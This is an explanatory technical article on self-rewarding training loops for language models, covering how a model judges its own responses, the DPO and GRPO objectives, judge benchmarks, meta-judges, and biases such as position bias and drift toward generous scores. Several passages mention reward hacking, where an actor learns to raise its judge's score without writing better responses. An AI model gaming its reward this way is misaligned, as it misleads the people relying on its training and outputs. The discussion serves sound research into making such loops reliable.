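# Training a language model to judge as well as to respond in self-improvement loops

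## Self-rewarding loops and the judge inside them

A self-rewarding loop trains a language model on its own assessments of its responses. The model writes several responses to a prompt, scores them, and trains on the scores, so that responses like the ones it rated highly become more likely. The updated model then repeats the process. No person labels these responses, which makes the method cheap but also lets the model's scoring mistakes go straight into its training data.

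The model is the *actor* when it writes responses and the *judge* when it scores them. A *judgment* is the judge's whole output, including the written reasoning and the score or verdict. The *seed model* is the model that training starts from.

The self-rewarding loop grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), long the usual way to turn a raw language model into an assistant. In RLHF, people compare pairs of responses. Developers fit a reward model (a separate network that reads a response and returns a number) to these comparisons, then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) identified two limits of this method. The human comparisons cap the quality of the reward model, and the reward model stays frozen while the language model continues to train. They dropped the separate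 network and prompted the language model itself to score responses, so that the scorer could change along with the model.

### One round of the loop

Yuan and colleagues, at Meta and New York University, used the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open-weight model from 2023. One round runs as follows.

1. A separate, fixed chat model writes new prompts in the style of a few examples.
2. The actor samples four different responses to each prompt.
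3. The judge gives each response a short justification and a score out of five. Because the scores vary from one sample to the next, it scores every response three times and the loop takes the average.
4. The highest-scoring and the lowest-scoring response form a *preference pair*, one marked as chosen and one as rejected. If their scores are equal, the pair drops out.
5. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model to make the chosen responses more likely relative to the rejected ones. The resulting model starts the next round, as actor and as judge.

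The scoring rubric is additive. A response earns one point for relevance, another for covering a substantial part of the question, a third for answering its basic elements usefully, a fourth for being clear, complete and well organised, and a fifth for expert quality with nothing superfluous. With the same model and test data, the model's judgments matched human rankings on 65.1% of response pairs under this rubric, but on 26.6% under an older one that asked it to choose among five described quality levels. It is therefore probably worth trying several judge prompts before training anything in a loop.

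The judge's initial training also relied on human data. Open Assistant, an open dataset, has several human-written replies per prompt, ranked by people, but no written judgments. Yuan and colleagues therefore had a lightly fine-tuned version of the model write judgments, and kept those whose scores put the replies in the same order as the human rankings. They then discarded some of the examples scored 4, the most common score, to keep the judge from giving every reply a 4. That left 1,630 examples for training the judge and 541 for testing it. The initial training also included 3,200 human-written replies for the actor.

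After this initial training, the two self-rewarding rounds used no judge examples, only response pairs (3,964 in the first round and 6,942 in the second). The judge's agreement with human rankings still rose, from 78.7% to 80.4% and then to 81.7%. A model trained without any judge examples had reached 65.1%. So 13.6 of the 16.6 points gained came from the judge examples, which had been filtered using human rankings, and 3.0 came from the loop itself.

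Yuan and colleagues also ran the loop without the judge examples. The judge then often failed to follow the scoring format, and when it did, its scores converged on 4. Because so many scores tied, the two rounds yielded only 541 and 429 usable pairs. The responses still improved on the baseline but were much worse than those from the main run. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of a worse judge from that of a much smaller training set, though the bad judging also caused the shortage.

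The share of responses that GPT-4 preferred to those of GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model of the time, rose from 9.94% to 15.38% and then to 20.44%. Average length also rose, from 1,092 to 2,552 characters, and model judges are known to favour long responses, so some of the gain may have come from padding. Later work suggests that the loop does more than make responses longer. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) reports a rerun of the loop from a smaller seed model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with a rule that prefers the shorter response when scores are close. Over four rounds, the length-controlled win rate, which statistically removes the effect of length, rose from 25.5% to 35.5%, while the average response stayed near 2,000 characters.

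Mathematics and logical reasoning were the exception, with little or no gain. Yuan and colleagues concluded that the training mainly helped the model use knowledge it already had. They suspected that the gains were small because the seed prompts contain few reasoning tasks. Another possible cause is that the judge cannot tell a correct derivation from a wrong one, so its scores cannot teach the model the difference. A year later, *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) still described weak results in mathematics as a general failing of self-rewarding methods.

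### From scores to changes in the model

DPO starts from the objective of RLHF: find the model that earns the highest reward $r(x,y)$ for response $y$ to prompt $x$, minus a penalty for drifting away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best model under that objective gives each response the probability

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta} \,/\, Z(x),$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turned the equation round and read the reward off the model: $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. They combined this with a standard model of preferences, in which the probability that one response beats another depends only on the difference between their rewards. The term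 with $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that needs no reward model at all:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad h_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $y_w$ is the chosen response, $y_l$ the rejected one, $\pi_\theta$ the model in training, and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. $h_\theta(y)$ is positive when the model in training gives a response a higher probability than the reference model does. The reference model is normally a frozen copy of the model from before this training. Each update raises the probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, more strongly when the model still ranks the pair wrongly. A smaller $\beta$ lets the model move further from the reference.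 Yuan and colleagues used 0.1.

The same loss can train the judge if $x$ is a judging prompt and $y_w$ and $y_l$ are judgments rather than answers to a user. The difficulty is knowing which judgment to label "chosen". The labels can come from a meta-judge, a model that compares two judgments of the same response. They can also come from synthetic contrasting pairs, in which one response is worse by design, so the right verdict is known in advance.

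Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, trains on a numerical reward for each output instead of on pairs of outputs. The model samples a group of outputs for one input, and each output $i$ receives a reward $r_i$. The algorithm computes an advantage, $A_i = (r_i - \text{mean}(r))/\text{std}(r)$, and makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, within limits on how far the model may move. For example, if the model writes eight judgments of the same two responses, two might reach the right verdict and earn 1 while six earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the correct judgments get an advantage of about +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. If all eight earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from the group. Older reinforcement learning methods estimate the baseline with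 a second network of similar size, and GRPO saves that memory by using the group average. However, the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often uses far more samples per prompt, because it compares each output only with others in its group.

Rejection sampling is simpler than either. The model samples many outputs, a check removes the bad ones, and the model is fine-tuned on the rest as if they were human demonstrations. Meta used it for the chat models in *Llama 2* (2023), with a reward model as the check. For mathematics, the check can be whether the final answer is correct. *RewardBench 2* (2025) distinguishes rejection sampling from best-of-N sampling, which also picks the highest-scoring output but does so when the model is used and doesn't change its weights.

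Yuan and colleagues produced their judge examples by rejection sampling, keeping those that agreed with human rankings. They also tried rejection sampling on responses, fine-tuning on 11,254 that the judge had given a full five points. The resulting model won 29% of comparisons with the baseline and lost 30%. Training on preference pairs from the same kind of judge did help. Much of what the model learns seems to come from the contrast with the rejected response, at least when the scores come from a judge of this quality.

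### The case for training the judge as well

The actor can learn only from differences in the judge's scores. If two responses differ in quality but the judge scores them equally, the pair is left out of training. If the judge scores the worse response higher, DPO trains the actor to favor it.

Judging errors weaken the DPO training signal. At the first step the model still equals its reference, so every pair carries the same weight. If the labels are right with probability $q$ and the errors are random, the average update in the right direction is $q - (1-q) = 2q - 1$ times what perfect labels would give. That is 0.30 at 65.1% accuracy and 0.63 at 81.7%, about twice as much from the same number of pairs. The real figures in the loop are probably higher, because it pairs the best response with the worst, and such pairs are easier to judge than average ones. But errors are often not random.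 A judge that favors long responses repeats the same mistake across many pairs, which steadily trains the model to be verbose.

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* concludes that a loop should train the judge directly. It argues that self-rewarding training improves the actor but neglects the judge, so progress soon levels off or, worse, the actor learns to raise its score without writing better responses (*reward hacking*). This neglect seems common. In their survey *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models*, Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira (2026) found that most self-improvement methods that use a model as judge improve the outputs and leave the judge unchanged.

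A reasonable objection to separate judge training is that judging is a form of instruction following, so a model that gets better at following instructions may also get better at judging. Yuan and colleagues gave this explanation for the rise from 78.7% to 81.7% in rounds without judge data. If this effect is large enough, separate judge training wastes compute.

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, tested how much the loop depends on its judge. They measured how often a model's scores for its own current responses agreed with those of an outside judge, GPT-5, and then altered a controlled share of the self-scores before training. In a safety task with Llama-3.1-8B, the responses improved over three rounds when agreement started at about 85% or higher, but got worse by 13 points when it started at 72%. The threshold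 was different for a smaller model, so these numbers do not carry over to other loops. The outside judge is also a model. Still, it is clear enough that the loop does harm below some level of judging skill.

In a control experiment, the judge stayed frozen while the actor trained. Both versions shared the same first update on corrupted labels. Between that update and the third round, response quality fell by a further 12.8 points when the judge changed alongside the actor, and by 0.1 points when the judge was frozen. When the judge shares its weights with the actor, training on bad labels also makes the judge worse, and its errors then degrade the actor further. This supports the view that judge quality governs the loop, but it is a problem for anyone who wants the judge to keep learning, because an evolving judge is better than a frozen one only if something steers it towards correct judgments.

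The case for training the judge rests on the hypothesis that a model's judgments can become more accurate with few or no new human labels, and that a more accurate judge then produces a better actor. These two claims need separate tests, because a judge can improve on a benchmark of other models' responses and still be poor at ranking its own actor's responses.

### Scoring one response or comparing two

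Yuan and colleagues use a *pointwise* judge, which reads one response and scores it. A *pairwise* judge reads two responses and picks the better one. Under a typical pairwise prompt, printed in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), the judge should weigh qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, and ignore the order and length of the responses.

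Pairwise judging shows the model both responses together, which should help when they are close in quality, but it requires more judgments. To rank four responses, a pointwise judge needs four judgments, while a pairwise judge that compares every pair in both orders needs twelve. For seven responses, the numbers are seven and forty-two.

Pairwise and pointwise judges also have different weaknesses. Pairwise judges show *position bias*, a tendency to prefer a response because of its place in the prompt, and telling them to ignore the order does not reliably remove it. A pointwise judge cannot have this bias because it sees one response at a time, but it is prone to ties, especially on a coarse scale where two decent answers both get a 4. Averaging several scores for each response breaks many of the ties but requires more judgments.

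### How to measure a judge

The basic measure of a judge is agreement, the share of response pairs on which it prefers the response that a reference label marks as better. The label may come from people, from a check on which answer is correct, or from a stronger model, and its source affects what agreement shows. For one of its tests, *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* used GPT-4's preferences as the reference and kept only the 170 pairs on which GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders. Agreement on those pairs shows how closely a judge's preferences match GPT-4's, and the filter removes many of the pairs whose responses are close in quality.

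The usual way to score a tie is to count it as half a correct answer, since a forced guess would be right half the time. A judge that gets 50 of 100 pairs right, gets 20 wrong and ties on 30 has an agreement of 65% under this rule, 71% if ties are excluded, and 50% if they count as misses. Comparing agreement between two papers therefore means little unless the reader knows which rule each one used.

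For pairwise judges, the stricter measure is *position-consistent accuracy*, the share of pairs that the judge gets right in both orders. A broken judge that always picks the first response is right in exactly one of the two orders for each pair, so its average accuracy is 50%, the same as a coin flip, but its position-consistent accuracy is 0%. A judge that flips a coin gets 25% of pairs right in both orders, so a score in the thirties is weak but above chance.

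*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study of judges trained to reason, reports how response order affected the verdicts of an ordinary model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On a large set of pairs with checkable answers, the model was right 54.7% of the time with the responses in one order and 54.1% with them reversed, but it was right in both orders on only 30.2% of the pairs. Two independent guesses with those accuracies would both be right 29.6% of the time, so the content of the responses had hardly any consistent influence on the verdict. On a harder set, changing the order lowered the model's accuracy from 67.4% to 42.3%, and it was right in both orders on 32.3% of the pairs.

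As a pointwise judge, the same model scored the better response strictly higher on 42.9% of the pairs with checkable answers and tied on 25.1%. Counting ties as half gives 55.5%, about the same as its average as a pairwise judge, but on the strict measure the pointwise format leads by almost 13 points. The strict measure is more useful for a loop that discards tied pairs, because a tie loses one training example, while a verdict that changes with the order of the responses can put a wrong label into the data.

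Any such figure is an estimate from a limited number of pairs. Its standard error, the typical size of the chance deviation, is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

for an accuracy $p$ on $n$ independent pairs. With $p$ near 50%, that is about 3.8 points for 170 pairs and 0.5 points for 10,000. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors to either side, so on 170 pairs a judge at 55% is indistinguishable from a coin. If many pairs share a prompt they are not independent, and the formula is too optimistic.

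The evidence Yuan and colleagues reported for spillover, in which judging improves as a side effect of training the model to respond, is only suggestive. Their 541 test examples, with an average of 2.85 responses per instruction, make roughly 500 pairs, which gives a standard error of about 1.8 points at 80% accuracy. The first rise in accuracy, from 65.1% to 78.7%, is far too large to be chance, but the later rises, to 80.4% and then 81.7%, are each no bigger than one standard error. Rank correlation with the human rankings also rose in those later rounds, from 0.279 to 0.349. Since every model judged the same pairs, a paired test might have been more decisive.

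### The benchmarks

Five of the recurring benchmarks in this literature test judges, and two test responses. The judge benchmark sizes come from Whitehouse and colleagues, and the standard errors come from the formula at 50%.

| Benchmark | Tests | What it contains | Size and standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | judges | Pairs from chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning prompts | About 3,000 pairs; 0.9 points |
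| JudgeBench | judges | Difficult pairs in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding | 350 pairs; 2.7 points |
| RM-Bench | judges | Pairs with subtle differences in content and distracting differences in style | About 4,000 samples; 0.8 points |
| PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations) | judges | Human votes on chat responses in one part, answers that can be checked in the other | 10,200 and 12,700 pairs; 0.5 and 0.4 points |
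| FollowBenchEval | judges | Pairs that test whether a response meets several constraints at once, such as a word limit and a required word | 205 pairs; 3.5 points |
| AlpacaEval 2 | responses | Everyday chat prompts, with GPT-4 comparing each response to one from GPT-4 Turbo | 805 prompts; 1.8 points |
| Arena-Hard | responses | More complex and demanding user questions, again with GPT-4 as judge | 95% intervals of about ±2 points in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* |

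Scores on different rows are not comparable. Whitehouse and colleagues report position-consistent accuracy for JudgeBench and FollowBenchEval, and accuracy in a single random order for the other three. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gets 69.5% on RewardBench and 32.3% on JudgeBench, partly because JudgeBench is harder and partly because position-consistent accuracy is a stricter measure.

GPT-4 judges both response benchmarks, so a loop can gain on them by learning to produce responses that GPT-4 scores highly. AlpacaEval 2 offers a length-controlled win rate because GPT-4's most obvious bias is toward longer responses. Yuan and colleagues acknowledged the problem of using one language model for the training reward and another for the final evaluation. In a small check, they compared responses to 50 prompts themselves, under blind conditions, and agreed with GPT-4 that later rounds were better.

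## Ranking the model's own judgments with a meta-judge

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* uses the model itself to label the judgment pairs that DPO needs, so the model acts as meta-judge of its own judgments as well as actor and judge. People could label the pairs instead, but they would have to read a prompt, a response and two written assessments for each label. The method, called Meta-Rewarding, rests on the hope that comparing two assessments is easier than writing a good one, because a misapplied rubric is easier to notice next to a better application of it.

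The seed model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The loop added no human labels, but the model had already learned something from human rankings because the researchers fine-tuned it beforehand on judge examples from Yuan and colleagues.

### From eleven judgments to one training pair

The actor writes seven responses to each prompt, and the judge scores every response eleven times with the five-point rubric that Yuan and colleagues used. The researchers settled on eleven after early experiments in which more judgments gave a similar or worse correlation with human rankings. The average scores decide which responses train the actor. The same judgments also yield a training pair for the judge:

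1. For each prompt, the loop picks the response whose eleven scores have the highest variance, which is where the judge is least certain. Suppose one response gets a 4 ten times and a 5 once, a variance of 0.08, and another gets a 2 four times and a 4 seven times, a variance of 0.93. The loop picks the one with the 2s and 4s.
2. The meta-judge compares the judgments of that response two at a time. Its prompt contains the user's question, the response, the rubric and both judgments. It explains which judgment is more accurate under the rubric and then names a winner. Every pair goes through twice, with the order swapped.
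3. The loop weights each win by the position of the winner and enters it in a table, the *battle matrix*.
4. From the battle matrix it computes an Elo score for each judgment. Elo scores come from chess, where they rate players by their results against each other.
5. The judgment with the highest Elo score becomes the chosen one and the judgment with the lowest becomes the rejected one.
6. If the chosen judgment is too long, the pair drops out. The limit was 1,100 characters in the first round and 1,000 in the second.
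7. DPO trains the model on these pairs together with the actor's pairs.

The length limit is there because the meta-judge, like the judge, tends to prefer longer texts. It is a crude remedy, since a judgment of 900 characters can still be chosen over one of 500 just because it is longer.

Meta-judging also takes a lot of compute. Eleven judgments form 55 pairs, and comparing each pair in both orders makes 110 comparisons for a single response. With 5,000 prompts per round, that is up to 550,000 comparisons, in addition to roughly 385,000 judgments. Picking one response per prompt focuses the comparisons on the uncertain cases and takes a seventh as many as ranking the judgments of all seven responses.

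### Turning comparisons into Elo scores

Let $w_1$ be the number of comparisons won by the judgment in first position and $w_2$ the number won by the judgment in second position. The position weights are

$$\omega_1 = \frac{w_2}{w_1 + w_2}, \qquad \omega_2 = \frac{w_1}{w_1 + w_2},$$

so a win counts for less in the position that wins more often. The entry $B_{mn}$ of the battle matrix is the credit that judgment $m$ earns against judgment $n$. It gets $\omega_1$ if $m$ wins when it stands first, plus $\omega_2$ if $m$ wins when it stands second. Ties and unreadable verdicts earn nothing. The Elo scores $\varepsilon$ are then the numbers that make the recorded results most likely, that is, those that maximise

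$$\sum_{m,n} B_{mn} \log \sigma(\varepsilon_m - \varepsilon_n),$$

where $\sigma$ is again the logistic function. This is the same model of preferences that DPO uses.

Suppose the judgment in first position wins 60% of all comparisons, so a win in first position counts 0.4 and a win in second position counts 0.6. Among three judgments, judgment 1 beats judgment 2 in both orders, so $B_{12} = 0.4 + 0.6 = 1$ and $B_{21} = 0$. Judgment 2 also beats judgment 3 in both orders, so $B_{23} = 1$ and $B_{32} = 0$. Between judgments 1 and 3, whichever comes first wins, so $B_{13} = B_{31} = 0.4$.

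Only differences between the scores matter, so judgment 2 can sit at zero. The results are symmetrical around it, which puts judgment 1 at $a$ and judgment 3 at $-a$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$1 - \sigma(a) = 0.4 \tanh(a),$$

and the solution is $a \approx 0.91$. The Elo scores are therefore about 0.91, 0 and −0.91. Judgment 1 becomes the chosen judgment and judgment 3 the rejected one, although the meta-judge never consistently preferred one to the other. The ranking comes entirely from their results against judgment 2. According to the fitted scores, judgment 1 would beat judgment 3 in 86% of comparisons.

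The example also shows that the position weights matter less than one might expect. They add up to one, so a judgment that wins in both orders earns 1 whatever the weights are. When position decides the winner, both judgments earn the same credit. Swapping the order, rather than the weights, therefore cancels position bias. The weights mostly set how strongly a split result pulls two scores together, and they favor one judgment directly only when one of the two verdicts is a tie or unreadable.

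If a judgment wins every comparison, no finite Elo score maximises the likelihood, because a higher score always fits slightly better. The order of the judgments is still clear, but an implementation needs to cap the scores or add a small penalty on large ones.

### Did the judge get better?

The researchers compared Meta-Rewarding with a Self-Rewarding baseline that used the same seed model and a similar control on response length but no judge pairs. They tested the judges in three ways. The first test used the 170 pairs of seed-model responses labeled by GPT-4. In the second, each judge chose its own pairs by ranking seven responses from the seed model, and GPT-4 then compared the highest-ranked response with the lowest-ranked. The third used 580 human-ranked responses to 190 prompts from Open Assistant.

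| Model | GPT-4 pairs, ties as half | Self-chosen pairs, ties excluded | Human rankings, ties as half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed model | 55.95% | 61.03% | 62.81% |
| After the judge examples | 51.48% | 73.51% | 63.20% |
| Self-Rewarding, round 1 | 56.54% | 59.59% | 63.04% |
| Self-Rewarding, round 2 | 52.67% | 60.00% | 64.14% |
| Self-Rewarding, round 3 | 55.65% | 72.68% | 60.23% |
| Self-Rewarding, round 4 | 52.97% | 78.42% | 61.48% |
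| Meta-Rewarding, round 1 | 56.54% | 68.75% | 57.73% |
| Meta-Rewarding, round 2 | 55.05% | 72.34% | 66.64% |
| Meta-Rewarding, round 3 | 58.63% | 76.80% | 63.35% |
| Meta-Rewarding, round 4 | 57.44% | 79.33% | 62.96% |

On the GPT-4 pairs, agreement rose from 55.95% for the seed model to 57.44% after four rounds, a gain of two or three pairs out of 170. The standard error is 3.8 points, so the final judge is less than two standard errors above a coin flip. The paper emphasizes a lead of more than six points over Self-Rewarding, which appears in round 4 when ties are excluded (59.54% against 53.12%). For two independent samples of this size, the standard error of the difference would be about 5.4 points. Both judges were tested on the same pairs, so a paired test could be more sensitive, but on the published figures the lead may well be due to chance.

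The largest improvement in the paper was on the self-chosen pairs, where Meta-Rewarding led Self-Rewarding by 12.34 points in round 2, mostly because Self-Rewarding got worse. Before either loop started, the model fine-tuned on the judge examples scored 73.51%. Self-Rewarding then dropped to about 60% for two rounds. In the same two rounds, the only ones in which it trained on judge pairs, Meta-Rewarding dropped to 68.75% and recovered to 72.34%, still slightly below its starting point. Both methods then improved while training on response pairs alone, and they finished at 79.33% and 78.42%. With ties counted as half, the final figures are 64.50% and 64.44%.

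On a charitable reading, the meta-judge prevented an early decline in judging that the baseline suffered. That would be useful, since bad labels in early rounds carry over into later ones. But even the 12.34-point difference should be treated with caution. With a hundred untied pairs per model, for example, it would be a little under two standard errors. The two ways of counting ties also imply that about half of the self-chosen pairs were ties, probably because GPT-4's verdict changed with the order of the responses. Excluding them leaves the easier half. Each judge also picks its own pairs, so the judges are compared on different pairs.

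Agreement with people is the most relevant of the three measures, and it showed no lasting improvement. It fell from 63.20% to 57.73% in round 1, rose to 66.64% in round 2, and was 62.96% after round 4. The rank correlation moved the same way, from 0.321 to 0.210, then 0.382, and finally 0.326. The human test contains roughly 600 pairs, which gives a standard error of about two points, so the swing between rounds 1 and 2 is probably real, but the difference between the start and the end is not distinguishable from zero. The judge examples themselves added only 0.4 points of agreement, compared with the 13.6 that Yuan and colleagues saw with a larger and older model. Llama-3-8B-Instruct could perhaps already do most of what those examples teach.

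The 2024 version of *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* acknowledged that the gain in human agreement was not sustained, and suggested that the model's responses had drifted away from the human-written ones in the test set. It also listed a limitation: the judge improved little on responses it had not written itself. The version that appeared at the EMNLP conference in November 2025 has the same judge results but omits both remarks and reports only a notable increase in correlation with human judgment. The full results are in its appendix, and the main text alone gives too favorable a picture.

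Meta-Rewarding's responses ended ahead of the baseline's, with a length-controlled win rate of 39.4% compared with 35.5%. The two final judges are so close on the self-chosen pairs that a better judge at the end of training is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Better labels in the early rounds may explain part of it.

### The drift towards high scores

The meta-judge's behavior changed sharply after a single round of training. When two judgments gave different scores, it preferred the one with the higher score in 63.04% of cases in round 1 and 97.68% in round 2. The round 1 preference could be reasonable if the judge tends to score too low, since the higher score would then be right more often. But a meta-judge that picks the higher score almost every time is no longer responding to the quality of the response or the reasoning about it.

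The paper's measure of position bias also rose, from 43.92% to 68.11% overall and from 47.79% to 87.75% for judgments with the same score. It is not entirely clear whether these figures count wins for the judgment shown first or verdicts that change when the order is swapped. Either way, at least three quarters of the round 2 verdicts on equally scored judgments depended on which judgment came first.

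Because of these two biases, the judge learns almost nothing except to score higher. When two judgments give the same score, their order decides most comparisons, and swapping the order cancels that effect. When the scores differ, the judgment with the higher score wins, so the Elo ranking mainly reflects the scores. The first step of the procedure makes this worse by picking the responses on which the scores disagree most. The chosen judgment is then nearly always generous and the rejected one strict, so DPO makes generous judgments more likely.

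Accordingly, the judge's mean score on a fixed set of responses from the seed model rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 in two rounds of judge training. Adding the same amount to every score would do no harm, since the loop uses only the ranking, but scores are capped at 5. If the judge adds 0.6 to two responses that previously averaged 3.8 and 4.6, they end at 4.4 and 5.0, and the gap between them shrinks from 0.8 to 0.6. The researchers report that the scores saturated and that the judge became less able to tell responses apart.

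The trained judge also began to give scores such as 4.5, 4.75 and 4.9, although the rubric allows only whole points. The researchers note that these fractions help separate good responses from slightly better ones. This only partly offsets the score compression, and because it arose by accident in training, another run may not reproduce it.

The bias may have grown so fast because the judge and the meta-judge share their weights. The first round of DPO made the model more likely to write high-scoring judgments. When the same model then compares two judgments, it may favor the one that resembles what it would now write. The experiment does not isolate this mechanism, but using a frozen copy of the model as the meta-judge would test it. The 63% preference for higher scores would remain, but it could not compound from round to round. The researchers trained on judge pairs only in the first two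 rounds, and they say that the persistent position bias hindered further improvement in the third.

### Errors that judge and meta-judge share

Even a meta-judge without a preference for high scores would have a more basic limitation. Write the judge's score for a response as

$$s = q + b + e,$$

where $q$ is the score the response deserves, $b$ is an error that the judge makes every time it sees this response, and $e$ is an error that changes from one sample to the next. The meta-judge is the same model, so its idea of the right score is likely to be close to $q + b$ too. If it prefers the judgment nearest to that, training reduces $e$ and leaves $b$ where it was.

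Suppose a padded response deserves a 3, but the model overrates long responses by a point. Its eleven judgments then cluster around 4, with a few 3s and 5s. The meta-judge is the same model, so it favors the 4s and rates a 3 as too low for a thorough response. The correct judgment may therefore be rejected, and the loop then trains the model to overrate long responses more consistently. Better Elo scores or more comparisons would not help, because every comparison would have the same bias.

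Silva and colleagues similarly conclude in their survey that adding layers of language models to judge each other has limited value, because the models have similar biases and meta-judging mostly checks internal consistency, not truth. They think human judgment remains essential, especially for subtle questions and those that involve values.

A judge's preference for its own kind of writing may be one such shared error. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, found that in most pairs of a judge and a response-writing model from the same family, the judge favored the model's responses more often than people and unrelated judges did. *Semantic Voting* (2025), which proposes a method of self-improvement without self-evaluation, identifies this bias as a weakness of self-judging and warns that it makes reward hacking more likely. In a self-rewarding loop, all candidate responses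 come from the same model, so a uniform bonus for its own writing cancels out. But the judge may still prefer the responses most typical of the model, and neither it nor the meta-judge is well placed to notice this.

The argument assumes that the model makes the same error when it checks a judgment as when it writes one, which is not true of some errors. For example, a judgment may claim that a response gives a source for a figure when the response gives none. The meta-judge can reread the response and catch the false claim, even if the same model made it. Careless mistakes like this belong mostly to $e$ in the formula, and meta-judging should be good at removing them.

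Some evidence of this kind comes from outside training. *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (2025), a benchmark for travel assistants that use tools, added a meta-judge because its judge had sometimes been too generous and had missed invented facts. The meta-judge checked the scores for 1,500 conversations and lowered 50 of them, or 3.3%. The researchers inspected all 50 and found that it had caught errors the judge had missed, mostly invented facts, which suggests that its corrections were precise. The 1,450 unchanged scores are less informative because they would include any errors that both stages missed. The researchers took the low correction rate as a sign that the judge was reliable, but the rate would also be low if both stages tended to miss the same errors.

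The travel benchmark also used its meta-judge more safely than Meta-Rewarding did, because the meta-judge could only lower a score and no model was trained on its output. A training loop selects for whatever the meta-judge rewards, so a moderate bias in the meta-judge grows into a large one.

### Self-Rationalization: judgment pairs with an outside label

Self-Rationalization, an October 2024 method that Silva and colleagues review alongside Meta-Rewarding, also trains a judge by DPO on pairs of its own judgments. The judge writes several judgments of the same input, each with a rationale followed by a score. The main difference from Meta-Rewarding is that the chosen judgment is one whose score matches the score already recorded in the training data. The method therefore requires a labeled dataset but no new labels.

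Its developers fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on scored responses and another on compared pairs, then merged the two into a single judge. This judge wrote ten judgments for each input. The developers then trained it with DPO for two rounds, the first on 5,000 inputs and the second on 500. In the best version, the scores of the chosen and rejected judgments had to differ by at least two points.

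The developers also tried other ways of choosing the pairs, and this comparison bears directly on Meta-Rewarding. The fine-tuned judge began at 68% on RewardBench, and the results were:

- Labels from the dataset, with a gap of at least two points, took it to 75%.
- The same labels with a gap of at least one point took it to 73%.
- Majority voting, where the most common of the ten scores counts as correct, took it to 72%.
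- Self-assessment, where the model rated its own judgments from 1 to 5 for the accuracy of the score and the quality of the rationale, left it at 68%.

Self-assessment is a form of meta-judging, and it added nothing. The developers investigated why and found that their model could not do the task and favored judgments with higher scores. The same bias appeared in Meta-Rewarding, which used a different seed model and prompt, so it is unlikely to be specific to one experiment. However, the self-assessment experiment was not a replication of Meta-Rewarding, because the model rated each judgment separately, without pairwise comparisons, position weights or Elo scores. Pairwise comparison might have done better.

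Majority voting used no labels at this stage either, and it gained four points where self-assessment gained none. That fits the distinction between $b$ and $e$. A majority vote removes much of the random error with no extra computation once the judgments exist, and the procedure itself does not favor generous scores. It cannot correct a shared error, and the labelled pairs did three points better. Majority voting is the obvious baseline for a loop without labels, and a meta-judge that needs 110 more calls per response should have to beat it. The comparison of Meta-Rewarding with Self-Rewarding does not show whether it would.

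The gains from labelled pairs were smaller on other measures. On BiGGen Bench, where judges give graded scores across many tasks, the correlation with human scores rose from 0.49 to 0.52 with the two-point gap but fell to 0.46 with the one-point gap. Human annotators preferred the trained judge's rationales to the fine-tuned judge's in 55% of cases. So even with outside labels, the training improved the scores more clearly than the explanations, which DPO rewarded only indirectly.

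### Later work on meta-judges

Much of the later work uses meta-judges to filter judgments instead of training on the meta-judges' preferences. Silva and colleagues describe a pipeline by Li, Mohamud and colleagues (2025) in which several models score each judgment against a detailed rubric, and judgments that score below a threshold are discarded. On judgments of JudgeBench pairs, the pipeline raised precision, the share of kept judgments that are correct, by more than 15% over the unfiltered judgments and by about 8% over a single meta-judge. The test covered only 350 judgments, and the models were much stronger than an 8-billion-parameter seed model. Still, filtering suits a self-rewarding loop, because the loop can always sample more judgments to replace the doubtful ones it discards.

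Using several different models also addresses the shared error in principle, since they may not all make the same mistake. In practice the benefit seems modest. Silva and colleagues report that Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a meta-judge over a pool of judges to be about as consistent as a single strong judge, with somewhat less position bias when the pool was larger. Adding a judge without the bias in question helped little unless the meta-judge could identify that judge. Using a pool also removes part of the appeal of a self-rewarding loop, which is that it needs only one model.

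Training a judge to resist position bias may be easier than correcting for the bias by weighting its verdicts afterwards. In *J4R*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter judge with a variant of GRPO designed to make it robust to response order. They report that the judge beat GPT-4o by 6.7% and the next-best small judge by 9% on difficult reasoning comparisons. The same idea could in principle apply to a meta-judge, whose verdict on two judgments should also not depend on their order. DeepSeekMath-V2, a later system for mathematical proofs, checks its verifier's assessments in a separate meta-verification step.

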